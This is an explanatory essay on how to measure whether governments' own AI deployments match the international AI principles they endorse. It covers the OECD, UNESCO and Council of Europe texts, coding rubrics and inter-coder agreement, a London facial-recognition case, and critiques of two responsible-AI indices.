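# Measuring the Gap Between the AI Principles Governments Sign and the AI They Use

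## What have governments promised about AI?

Since 2019, governments have endorsed international statements on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. The best known come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union; and a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The statements overlap heavily, and most call for AI that respects human rights and that people can understand and challenge.

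Over the same years, many of these governments began using AI themselves in welfare offices, police forces, border posts and armies. Judging whether their use of AI matches the principles they signed requires knowing what they promised, which is often less than a newspaper reader would assume. Some of the texts contain almost nothing about a government's own AI, and the only treaty among them has not entered into force.

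Suppose a country's benefits agency buys a model trained on past fraud cases. The model scores each new welfare claim, and an investigator looks into the claims with the highest scores and may stop payment during the investigation. Suppose also that the country's ministers have accepted the OECD's AI principles. Their formal acceptance is an endorsement, a term that covers binding treaties as well as summit communiqués. The principles are soft law, meaning international commitments that no court can enforce, so a claimant who lost her payments could not sue to enforce them. The model counts as a deployment once the agency uses it on real claims, but not while the agency is still planning it, buying it or testing it on closed files.

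### The OECD, G20 and UNESCO principles

The oldest of the major texts is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted in May 2019 and revised in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI, which produces text and images. It sets out five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for national policy. In July 2026 the OECD counted 47 adherents. A year earlier, the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) had counted Saudi Arabia among ten non-members to adopt the text. Together with the 38 members, that would make 48, and nobody seems to have explained the difference.

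OECD recommendations are "not legally binding", but they carry a political commitment, and the OECD expects that adherents "will do their best to implement them". The principles apply to "AI actors", which include "organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI", so they cover the benefits agency. The agency should make claimants aware when they are interacting with AI and keep its datasets and decisions traceable. It should also offer plain information about the data and logic behind a score "where feasible and useful", and give people harmed by the score enough information to challenge it. These provisions are all worded with "should", and most are softened further by phrases such as "appropriate to the context", so it is hard to show that an agency has clearly breached them.

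Checks on whether adherents implement the Recommendation are light. An OECD committee reports on implementation to the organisation's governing Council, with the next report due within five years of the latest revision and later ones at least every ten years. The first of these reports, OECD (2024), concluded that adherents were implementing the text. An earlier stocktake, OECD (2023), drew on the national strategies, advisory groups, ethics frameworks and regulation that countries had reported to the OECD's own policy observatory.

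Those are all evidence of implementation, meaning the domestic laws, bodies, budgets and procedures that a government adopts to carry out a commitment. In the welfare example, implementation might be a ministerial circular on AI in benefits decisions and an audit office with the staff to enforce it. The ministry could have both, and report both to the OECD, while claimants kept losing payments without being told they had been scored. The Recommendation also calls on governments to develop and use internationally comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment, which is a start toward better evidence.

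In June 2019, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies "welcomed" a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This brought in China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. The G20's principles are not binding either, and the group has no permanent secretariat to follow up on them.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest backing. The agency's General Conference adopted it on 23 November 2021, when UNESCO had 193 member states. The United States had left at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023. Like the OECD's recommendation, UNESCO's is soft law, but it goes further on how states themselves use AI. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and it calls for governments to assess the ethical impact of the systems that public bodies use. UNESCO relies on its members to report what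 they have done.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate it.

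A state that signs a treaty, however, mostly announces an intention. Under the general law of treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose after signing, but it takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies. This Convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union had deposited on 15 May. The Convention was therefore not in force and needed at least four more ratifications, including three from member states, since the EU is not one. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. If all four came in December 2026, that would be 1 April 2027.

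The Council of Europe's framework convention has 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. The others are the EU and five states outside the organisation, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. France and Germany are not listed separately from the EU. China, India, Brazil and Russia have not signed. In the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), officials cited the signatures as a sign of growing international commitment. Ratifications are a better measure of commitment, and the convention had one after two years.

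If the treaty enters into force, it will impose stricter requirements on a government's own AI than any of the soft-law texts. It applies to "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is a guide rather than an authoritative interpretation, "public authority" includes every level of government down to the municipality, and the treaty also covers companies that work under a public contract. By this reading, a benefits agency would still be covered if it outsourced its model. The report also lists the distribution of social welfare benefits among the uses whose risks a state should weigh.

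The state would have to ensure that any system that could significantly affect human rights is documented. Claimants would have to get enough information to contest decisions the system made or substantially shaped, and a real chance to complain to a competent authority. The state would also need a procedure for assessing and reducing risk throughout the system's life, including testing before first use where appropriate.

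One limit is the definition of AI, which the drafters took from the OECD. It covers systems that infer, "from the input [they receive], how to generate outputs", which the Council of Europe contrasts with simpler software that only executes rules people have written. The definition includes a model trained on old fraud cases but probably not a checklist that an official typed into a database ("flag anyone who has moved house three times in a year"), though the checklist may do the same harm to the same claimants.

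The Convention provides for oversight at two levels. At home, each Party must set up or designate at least one oversight body that works "independently and impartially" and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Internationally, the Parties meet in a Conference, and each must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. These reports cover implementation, meaning "the activities undertaken to give effect" to the Convention's application to public and private actors. The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but it has no power under the Convention to inspect a system or demand an agency's files. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no international court has automatic jurisdiction. Oversight therefore depends mostly on the domestic bodies, which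 each government chooses for itself.

### Exemptions for security and defence

Article 3 of the Convention allows a Party not to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided those activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and the Party's own democratic institutions. The article excludes defence unconditionally: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. That wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The article also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

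Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, told SecurityWeek that the treaty's principles and obligations were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised doubts about enforcement, and that the security clause was a prime example. The magazine itself worried that in tense times a state can define almost anything as a security matter.

The drafters tried to limit the clause, which by the Council of Europe's account applies only so far as an activity actually relates to national security. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, including the prevention of threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. It also covers dual-use systems when the state intends them for purposes other than national security. On this reading, the treaty plainly covers the benefits agency's fraud model, but it would plausibly exempt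 an intelligence service that ran the same model over the same claims to look for terrorist financing.

The limits on the Convention's national security exemption depend on enforcement, but the Convention does not define national security interests, and no international body has the authority to overrule a state that invokes them. Fanucci's criticism seems right about enforcement, even if the exemption is legally narrower than it first appears. The OECD's Recommendation, by contrast, has no security or defence exemption, presumably because a text that nobody can enforce does little to constrain a defence ministry.

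### The military declaration and the summits

A separate declaration covers military AI, which the treaty leaves open. The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and updated it that November. The 45 countries that joined included most of Washington's main allies but not China, Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. By March 2024 the number had reached 54, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that Libya and the Dominican Republic were among the new participants, and that the document is "not a binding treaty".

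The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), held in AGORA's online archive of AI policy, is unusual in being entirely about what governments do with their own systems. Endorsing states accept that they should take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law. They also accept that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that staff should be trained to guard against automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), and that armed forces should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

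The states also say they will "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures", but each state decides what is appropriate, and no outside body checks. At their first plenary meeting, in March 2024, they planned three working groups. Governments have continued to negotiate at a parallel series of summits on military AI, most recently in 2026.

The general AI summits have drawn more countries but produced less substantial texts. At Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with the risks of the most capable AI models and continued cooperation on them. Meetings followed in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement in Paris.

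Both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 three days after the first count, when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The official text on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not yet the other two. China, Russia, Iran, the United States and the EU are all on that list.

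The declaration they endorsed is very mild. The participants "take note of" voluntary platforms, charters and guidance notes on access to AI, skills, energy use and science. The declaration has no clause on how a government should run its own AI, and comes closest with the training of public officials. It also sets up no one to check compliance. A government that endorsed only the New Delhi text could run the welfare fraud model in complete secrecy without breaking any commitment it had made there.

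So the number of endorsements is a poor measure of commitment. More than ninety governments and organisations endorsed a text that places no requirements on their own AI systems, and the only text with binding duties for those systems has one ratification.

### Promises to act, to achieve and to talk

Lawyers distinguish a duty to act in a certain way from a duty to achieve a certain result, and diplomats regularly add a promise to keep meeting. One document can contain all three, and checking whether each was kept requires quite different evidence.

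The Convention's risk article requires each Party to "adopt or maintain measures for the identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation of risks". This is a promise about conduct, so nobody has to show that the measures made a model fairer. For the benefits agency, a researcher would look for the procedure and for signs that staff follow it, such as a dated risk assessment, test results and a log of changes.

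Under the article on safeguards, governments promise that where an AI system significantly affects human rights, "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" will be "available to persons affected thereby". Even well-kept ministry records cannot show whether they are. Someone has to find claimants whose payments stopped and find out whether they learned why and could do anything about it.

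The Convention requires that "The Parties shall consult periodically". Minutes and attendance lists are enough to verify that they do, but these records don't show how any AI system is deployed.

The type of promise can change within a few lines. Right after promising effective safeguards, the same article requires Parties only to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. That is a duty to try, and it may not apply at all in the fraud example, because the claimant only fills in a form, which the model then scores without interacting with her.

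Compliance is conduct that matches what a commitment requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the commitment caused. For example, a benefits agency might have told claimants about its fraud scores for a decade because an old data protection law requires it. If its government now ratifies the Convention, the agency complies on this point from the first day, but the treaty has not changed its conduct. An agency in another country might have told claimants nothing before ratification and now tell half of them. It is still in breach, but if the treaty prompted the change, the treaty has been much more effective there.

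According to the Council of Europe, the Convention's drafters wrote "adopt or maintain" so that a state could meet its duties with laws it already has. The EU did this when it ratified, declaring that it would apply the Convention to private companies through its AI Act, which dates from June 2024, three months before the Convention opened for signature.

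## What would count as a gap between principle and practice?

Anyone who claims that a government breaks its AI principles must be able to describe what keeping them would look like. The principles' wording seldom settles this, since an agency can "commit to transparency" and still do almost anything. Social scientists have the same problem with concepts such as poverty and press freedom, and they handle it by writing down a test in advance and applying it to every case. This method also works for AI principles, although the test always covers less than the principle does.

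### From a clause to a verdict

Measuring a gap starts with choosing a clause, because one principle usually contains several demands. The OECD's transparency principle (1.3) contains four: general understanding of AI systems, awareness of interacting with one, explanation of its outputs, and the means to challenge those outputs. The phrase "where feasible and useful" softens only the demand for an explanation, while "appropriate to the context" softens all four.

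For the welfare-fraud model, the clause on challenges is the best one to test. The awareness clause fits badly because the claimant never deals with the model, and under the explanation clause an agency can always argue that explaining a score isn't feasible. The challenge clause has neither weakness, and it concerns people who have lost money. The 2024 revision clarified what information people should get, so a fair coder (the person who assigns the scores) would judge a 2022 deployment by the 2019 wording.

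The OECD's text covers the fraud model and the agency that runs it, but the researcher still has to make two decisions about the test's coverage that can change the result. The first is whether twelve regional offices running the same model on their own claims count as one deployment or twelve. The second is whether the clause applies when an investigator, rather than the model, stops the payment, since the agency could argue that no AI system harmed anyone. A sensible rule is to apply the clause whenever the model's score was a reason for opening the investigation. Otherwise any agency could avoid the clause by having a person stop the payment.

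The researcher then names indicators, which are things an outsider can observe. Here the obvious evidence is the letter that a claimant receives when her payments stop. Claimants or their advisers can supply copies, and a freedom-of-information request may produce the templates. The ministry's AI strategy and ethics charter earn nothing on this test, however good they are. The coding rubric, meaning the written rules for which score a piece of evidence earns, might look like this:

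| Indicator | Met | Not met | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant learns that a model helped select her claim | Letters mention it in ordinary words | Letters give another reason, or none | The researcher has no letters or templates |
| She learns what information counted against her | Letters name the record or fact at issue | Letters refer only to "a review" or "irregularities" | The template has a blank for staff to fill in, and the researcher has no completed letters |
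| She learns how to contest the result | Letters give an office, a deadline and a way to send evidence | Letters omit any of these | The researcher has no letters or templates |

A deployment passes if it meets all three indicators, fails if it clearly misses any of them, and is otherwise undetermined. Missing evidence never counts as failure. Because this rule favors secretive agencies over open ones, the researcher should always publish the number of undetermined cases beside the number of failures. The G20 Research Group in Toronto, which grades governments on summit promises, also uses three grades, but its middle grade means partial compliance.

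Suppose a legal advice centre hands over thirty letters from the past year. Each letter states that the agency is reviewing the claim and gives the address and deadline for an appeal, so the agency meets the indicator on contesting the result. None mentions a model or any fact about the claimant, so the agency misses the other two indicators and fails overall.

The agency's best defence is that claimants who knew what raised their scores could teach others to avoid detection, which would make silence "appropriate to the context". That is a good reason not to publish the model's weights, but a poor reason not to tell a woman that the agency has the wrong address for her, which is the only disclosure the indicator requires. If the researcher had found only a web page about "advanced analytics", and the agency had refused to release its letters, the verdict would be undetermined.

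The test for a gap has to come from the text the governments share, rather than from each country's own transparency law. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, which compares AI rules across countries, found that governments with the same worries about transparency had chosen different legal requirements. If each country were tested against its own law, a country with a lax law would pass more easily than a country with a strict one.

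### Do two coders reach the same verdict?

A verdict is worth little if it depends on who reached it. So two people code the same cases separately, before they discuss any of them, and then compare. The plain percentage of matching verdicts flatters them, because two people who guessed would sometimes match. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

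Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each judge 50 deployments. Anna records 30 fails, 12 undetermined and 8 passes, and Ben records 28, 14 and 8. They give the same verdict on 42 deployments, so pₒ is 0.84. By chance they would both choose "fail" in 0.60 × 0.56 of cases, "undetermined" in 0.24 × 0.28 and "pass" in 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.43 in total. Kappa is then 0.41 / 0.57, or 0.72. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale labels this "substantial", though they admitted that their cut-off points were arbitrary.

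Now suppose that nearly every deployment fails, which is quite possible with government AI. Each coder records 45 fails and 5 passes, and they again agree on 42 of the 50. Chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.11. The coders agree on only one pass, so their verdicts hardly distinguish good deployments from bad ones. This is why researchers should publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa.

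A high kappa also doesn't show that the rubric has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is named after. Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayır (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, reached a kappa of 0.85 when two of them coded five international documents on AI ethics. They describe an "ethical implementation gap", but they compared how organisations propose to carry out shared principles. Their coding may be excellent, but it contains no information about any AI system in use.

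### One police camera, several verdicts

Live facial recognition is a harder case than the welfare letters, which few people would defend. Police cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist. Under the OECD's principle 1.2, those who run AI systems like this should respect human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. The United Kingdom has endorsed the principle, and London's Metropolitan Police use the technology in the street.

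In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), two High Court judges ruled on the force's policy. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a community worker. Officers stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him to a picture of his brother, and they threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

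Suppose a coder takes respect for human rights to mean that any intrusion on privacy needs clear rules that limit officers' discretion. The London policy passes this test, because the judges ruled on this point and found for the police. The policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where there is specific intelligence about a wanted person. The force divides London into hexagons and treats those with the top quarter of crime rates in each local command's territory as hotspots (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). South Wales Police's earlier use fails the test, because the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that the force had no clear criteria for whom it could look for and where.

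The judges' approval covers only the policy, which dates from September 2024, and not individual deployments. They accepted that officers might have used one watchlist at two locations, but treated that as a matter of how the force applied the policy, which was outside the case. Officers stopped Thompson more than six months before the force adopted the policy. He intends to appeal.

Most human rights lawyers would also require an intrusion to be proportionate, meaning necessary and worth the harm it does. The claimants did not raise this, and the judges refused to admit expert reports on how well the cameras work. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), or about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

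One of the arrests led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. Some readers will accept searching 2,700 people without suspicion for each arrest, and others will not. Nobody has reported how many arrests the same officers would have made without the cameras. The Croydon cameras were also fixed, and the judges declined to consider fixed cameras. If the principle is read as requiring proportionality, the rubric needs a threshold before it can give a verdict, and the OECD's text does not supply one.

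The evidence is even thinner if the coder reads the principle mainly as a ban on discrimination. The claimants worried that police would send the cameras disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live, but they brought no claim under the law on equality duties, and the concern did not persuade the judges that the policy was unlawful. Page calls this a missed opportunity and notes that the policy only has officers "consider" the effect on protected groups. A coder would need data on deployment locations and on false-match rates by ethnicity.

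Others believe that scanning a crowd without suspicion violates privacy, however careful the paperwork. By that standard every deployment fails, and no further evidence is necessary. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University who responded to a government consultation, lists a total ban in public places and a moratorium among the common proposals. A 2025 government survey, however, found 64% in favour of police use and 11% against, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. But rights exist partly to protect people from what a majority will accept, so the survey doesn't settle whether the scanning violates privacy.

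In 2022, Evani Radiya-Dixit of Cambridge University drew up minimum ethical and legal standards for police facial recognition and tested three British deployments against them. All three failed, according to Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition*. She examined trials that ran between 2016 and 2022, so her result does not contradict the judgment on London's newer policy.

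Coders who shared any one of these rubrics might agree almost perfectly, and their high kappa would hide the dispute over which rubric to use. It is more honest to publish the verdict under each reading. Verdicts can also change when the law does, even if the cameras stay the same. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in November, and if Parliament tightens the rules, a deployment that passes today on the legal reading may fail next year.

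### Can anyone breach an aspiration?

A government official could object to measuring this gap at all, on the grounds that principles are aspirations and that states chose the word "should" because they did not want rules. There is some support for this in legal philosophy. Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that a rule either applies or does not, while a principle has a weight that other considerations can exceed. The German jurist Robert Alexy later described principles as requirements to achieve something as far as circumstances allow. If the OECD's texts are principles in this sense, an agency that falls short has achieved less than it might have, and calling this a breach is a category mistake.

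The objection works against demanding tests but not against a minimum reading, which is the weakest interpretation on which the words still require something. People can disagree about how much information a claimant needs to challenge a fraud score, but giving her none breaches the clause on any interpretation. For facial recognition, a minimum reading of respect for human rights might be that police should not use a system in a way that their own country's courts have found unlawful. South Wales Police's early deployments fail even that test. A breach in this sense is a mismatch between what a state endorsed and what it does, and it carries no legal penalty. But a government that wants credit for endorsing a principle can hardly claim that no conduct would fall short of it.

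Minimum readings are lenient by design, so they produce a low estimate of the gap, and some agencies that a fair-minded reader would fail will pass. Some clauses have no usable minimum reading. The OECD's call to "proactively engage in responsible stewardship" in pursuit of beneficial outcomes is probably one, and a researcher should leave such clauses out instead of inventing a test for them.

People also mean different things by a minimum. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of "minimum, necessary" protections for police facial recognition in June 2026. Their list sets a minimum for a good law, which can be far more than the least that a vague principle requires.

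### Counting the failures

Once there are verdicts on many deployments, the gap is a simple fraction:

gap = deployments that breach the test / all deployments that the commitment covers

The figure can be interpreted only alongside the test used to produce it. If London's cameras were a country's only covered deployments, its gap on human rights could be 0% under the legal reading and 100% under the reading that rules out scanning crowds. The fraction also counts a fraud model that scores millions of claims the same as a small tool in one town hall, so a researcher may want a second version that weights each system by the number of people it affects.

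The numerator takes work to count, but the denominator, a government's total number of AI uses, is usually unknown. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government, but that few keep thorough internal lists of their uses. In *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services*, the journalist Mark Say writes that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that studies data and AI, has found that nobody has a comprehensive view of where Britain's public bodies use AI.

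Suppose a researcher finds 40 covered deployments, of which 18 fail, 12 pass and 10 are undetermined. Among these 40, the gap is between 45% (if every undetermined case would pass) and 70% (if every one would fail). If the government actually has 200 covered deployments, the gap could be anywhere from 9% (if all the unseen and undetermined ones would pass) to 94% (if they would all fail).

Researchers also cannot assume that the deployments they don't see resemble the ones they do. Journalists tend to find the systems that went wrong, while agencies prefer to disclose the ones they are proud of. A researcher who calculates a rate by dividing by the number of known cases assumes there are no others. Under certain assumptions, statisticians can estimate the unknown total from overlapping lists.

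### Rules that people follow to no effect

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt policies because others expect them to, and that doing so earns them legitimacy and resources whether or not the policies help with the work. When the policies get in the way, managers let daily practice carry on unchanged and avoid close inspection, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The two also noticed that such organisations prefer goals that are easy to meet. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients, which is easier to demonstrate than curing them. A plain case of decoupling would be a benefits ministry that publishes an AI ethics charter its fraud team has never opened.

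Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished failing to follow a policy from a less obvious gap, which they called means–ends decoupling. In this second kind, staff may follow a policy faithfully while it does little for its purpose. Bromley and Powell expected it to become more common as auditors and campaigners pressed organisations to show that they followed their policies.

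The rubric for the fraud model would not detect a gap in outcomes. If the agency adds a paragraph to every letter that mentions the model, names the disputed record and explains how to appeal, the deployment meets all three indicators and passes. But if most claimants cannot understand the paragraph, and appeals take five months while the rent is due, hardly anyone will get an error corrected. To detect this failure, the researcher has to add an outcome measure, such as the share of wrongful suspensions the agency reversed and how quickly it did so.

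The London police policy raises the same issue. It requires a proportionality assessment before every deployment, and the judges gave weight to the possibility that this would lead officers to refuse or modify a deployment. The case did not cover how often, if ever, that happens. If officers had completed hundreds of assessments without changing a single plan, the safeguard would look like means–ends decoupling.

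Some governance tools seem to have this defect built in. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed the questionnaires, frameworks and software that governments and international bodies publish to help people run AI responsibly, and warned that poor tools create "a false sense of confidence". Of 18 tools they examined closely, 38% contained faulty methods for measuring fairness or explaining a system's outputs, Kaye said in Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*. An agency could use such a tool as its publisher intended and still receive a certificate for an unfair model.

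The Ada Lovelace Institute encountered a closely related measurement problem in its 2026 briefing on claims that AI makes the public sector more productive. As Parker (2026) reports in *Measuring up*, British government estimates of the possible savings run as high as £45 billion a year, but some of the research behind such claims relies on staff guessing how much time AI saved them, with no option to say that a task took longer. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, adds that most studies measure time or money but not effects such as better services or greater equity.

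The institute had also interviewed social workers who used AI to transcribe their meetings. The number of minutes saved would be the same whether the social workers spent them with clients, as they hoped, or were given more cases, as some managers implied might happen.

The briefing's main advice on productivity, to measure "what matters, not just what is easy to quantify", applies equally to AI principles. Charters, training sessions and completed assessments are easy to count, and governments readily report them. The institute also recommends reporting ranges instead of single figures and checking what people say about themselves against what observers see. For the fraud model, that check would mean comparing the agency's account of its appeals process with the experience of claimants who went through it.

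## What have past attempts to score governments found?

Several organisations already grade governments on responsible AI, and their scores differ widely. The average country scores about 35 out of 100 on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which researchers at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa compile by looking for laws, institutions and programmes on seventeen AI topics. G20 members averaged 95% when a University of Toronto group checked whether they had kept a one-sentence promise on AI from their 2023 New Delhi summit declaration. None of the main scorecards tests a government's deployments one by one, and comparing any two requires knowing what earns points on each.

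### The Global Index on Responsible AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) scored 135 countries and territories. A local expert in each searched for public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The experts answered up to 382 questions, many of which applied only if there was something to report, and a central team reviewed their answers. The index recorded 376 frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines) and 828 government initiatives.

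A reviewer can catch a weak source this way, but is less likely to notice a case the local expert missed. A second, independent coder in each country would help but would be expensive.

Seventeen of the index's topics concern AI policy, including children's rights, redress and public procurement. For each one, the expert records whether a national framework covers it and how well. Binding rules score higher than guidelines, and the coding accounts for exemptions for defence and security. The expert then looks separately for government actions to implement the framework. These policy scores make up 60% of a country's mark, and the work of civil society groups makes up another 10%.

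The remaining 30% comes from other organisations' data on background conditions such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and the price of phones. As a result, Kosovo scores 18.59 overall, just ahead of Tajikistan, even though Kosovo scores zero on AI policy and Tajikistan scores 10.56. Nearly all of Kosovo's points come from conditions that have little to do with AI.

The index counts international texts only if they bind the country at home, so a government would earn nothing for endorsing everything from the OECD's principles to the New Delhi Declaration. This sensible rule stops governments from collecting points for signatures, but it also means the index can't show whether a government keeps the promises it makes abroad. The index compares a government's domestic policies with its domestic activity.

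The best-known result is that, where a government had adopted a framework, the local expert found something it had done to carry the framework out in 55% of cases. A case is one topic in one country, so 17 topics and 135 countries give 2,295 possible cases. Adopted frameworks cover 42% of these, or about 960, and the experts found evidence of implementation in roughly 530. In the Global South, meaning developing economies, the implementation rate is 45%.

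The most common activities were training courses, workshops and operational programmes. Of 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had run courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Under this scoring method, a single workshop for managers could count as implementing a transparency policy.

The index can also undercount, because a local expert in a country with poor public records will miss things. So 55% probably overestimates serious implementation and underestimates activity of any kind. Robert Opp, the UN Development Programme's chief digital officer, argues in a foreword that low scores often reflect a lack of money, technical staff and bargaining power rather than a lack of ambition. He may well be right, but the index cannot separate these causes.

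Transparency is the most widely covered topic, with frameworks in 58% of countries, but in 60% of these cases experts found no sign that anyone was putting the framework into practice. Governments have done least about their own systems. Only 18% of countries have a framework that requires public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

Adams and colleagues also found that frameworks are spreading faster than binding rules. Since the first edition in 2024, the average number of topics covered has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in richer countries. But 78% of the Global South's cases of coverage are non-binding, compared with 42% elsewhere. The EU's AI Act produced 51 of the 76 new binding cases, because one law can count for every member state on up to ten topics.

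### What documented misuse costs a country

One part of the index does concern deployments. The experts looked for credible evidence that a government had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy, and found it in 35 countries. More than half of those cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The other categories include social scoring, discriminatory public services, misuse in policing, AI-driven disinformation or cyberattacks, and AI in armed conflict. The 35 countries include Belarus, China, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, but also Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

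The experts recorded at most one case per category and did not weigh its harm, so a city's face-scanning cameras could count as much as a nationwide surveillance system.

Adams and colleagues then multiply the country's score by 0.96 for one category of misuse, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three, and 0.90 for four or more, so no country can lose more than a tenth of its points. Dividing a country's final score by the average of its scores in the index's five areas shows which penalty it received. China's average is 48.42 and its final score is 43.58, a ratio of 0.90, so it received the maximum penalty. The index is meant to expose such misuse, but the penalty lowered China's score by less than five points, and China still ranks 42nd, just above Ukraine and India.

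The Netherlands also received the maximum penalty, which lowered its average from 77.23, the highest in the world, to 69.51 and put it in fifth place. Saudi Arabia and Myanmar each lost only 4%, the penalty for one category. Egypt, Vietnam and Turkmenistan lost nothing.

The Dutch government is unlikely to misuse AI in more ways than Myanmar's does. More likely, the Netherlands has more journalists, courts and campaigners who find and publish such cases. In statistical terms, the two countries differ in detection probability, the chance that an existing deployment appears in a given source. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and reply that the variety of countries on the list shows that collecting such data is feasible. That reply is a better defence of publishing the list than of using it to rank countries, since countries are penalised partly for having a free press.

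They also concede that a serious violator can still score well. Capping the penalty may be the least bad choice, because a larger penalty would lower open countries' scores even more, and with no penalty, misuse would not affect a government's score.

Thirty-five is a minimum for the countries studied, and also for the world, because the team covered only countries where it could recruit a suitable expert. Its list of 135 does not include Russia, Iran or Türkiye.

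### Points for endorsement in the CAIDP index

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation founded in 2020, has published a rival index since 2021. Marc Rotenberg, its founder, presented the sixth edition in May 2026. According to Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, it covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages and draws on 1,483 contributors. CAIDP sorts the countries into five tiers according to twelve metrics, which fall into three groups:

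| What earns the credit | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Endorsement alone | OECD AI principles; Universal Declaration of Human Rights; Council of Europe's AI treaty; guidance on AI and privacy |
| Implementing an international text | OECD AI principles; Universal Declaration of Human Rights; UNESCO's recommendation |
| Domestic arrangements | Public participation in AI policy (listed twice); accessible policy documents; an independent AI agency; algorithmic transparency |

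Four of the twelve metrics reward endorsement alone. If all twelve carry equal weight, a government can earn a third of the total score without changing its AI. One of the four measures endorsement of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is evidence of a country's stance on human rights but not of how it uses AI.

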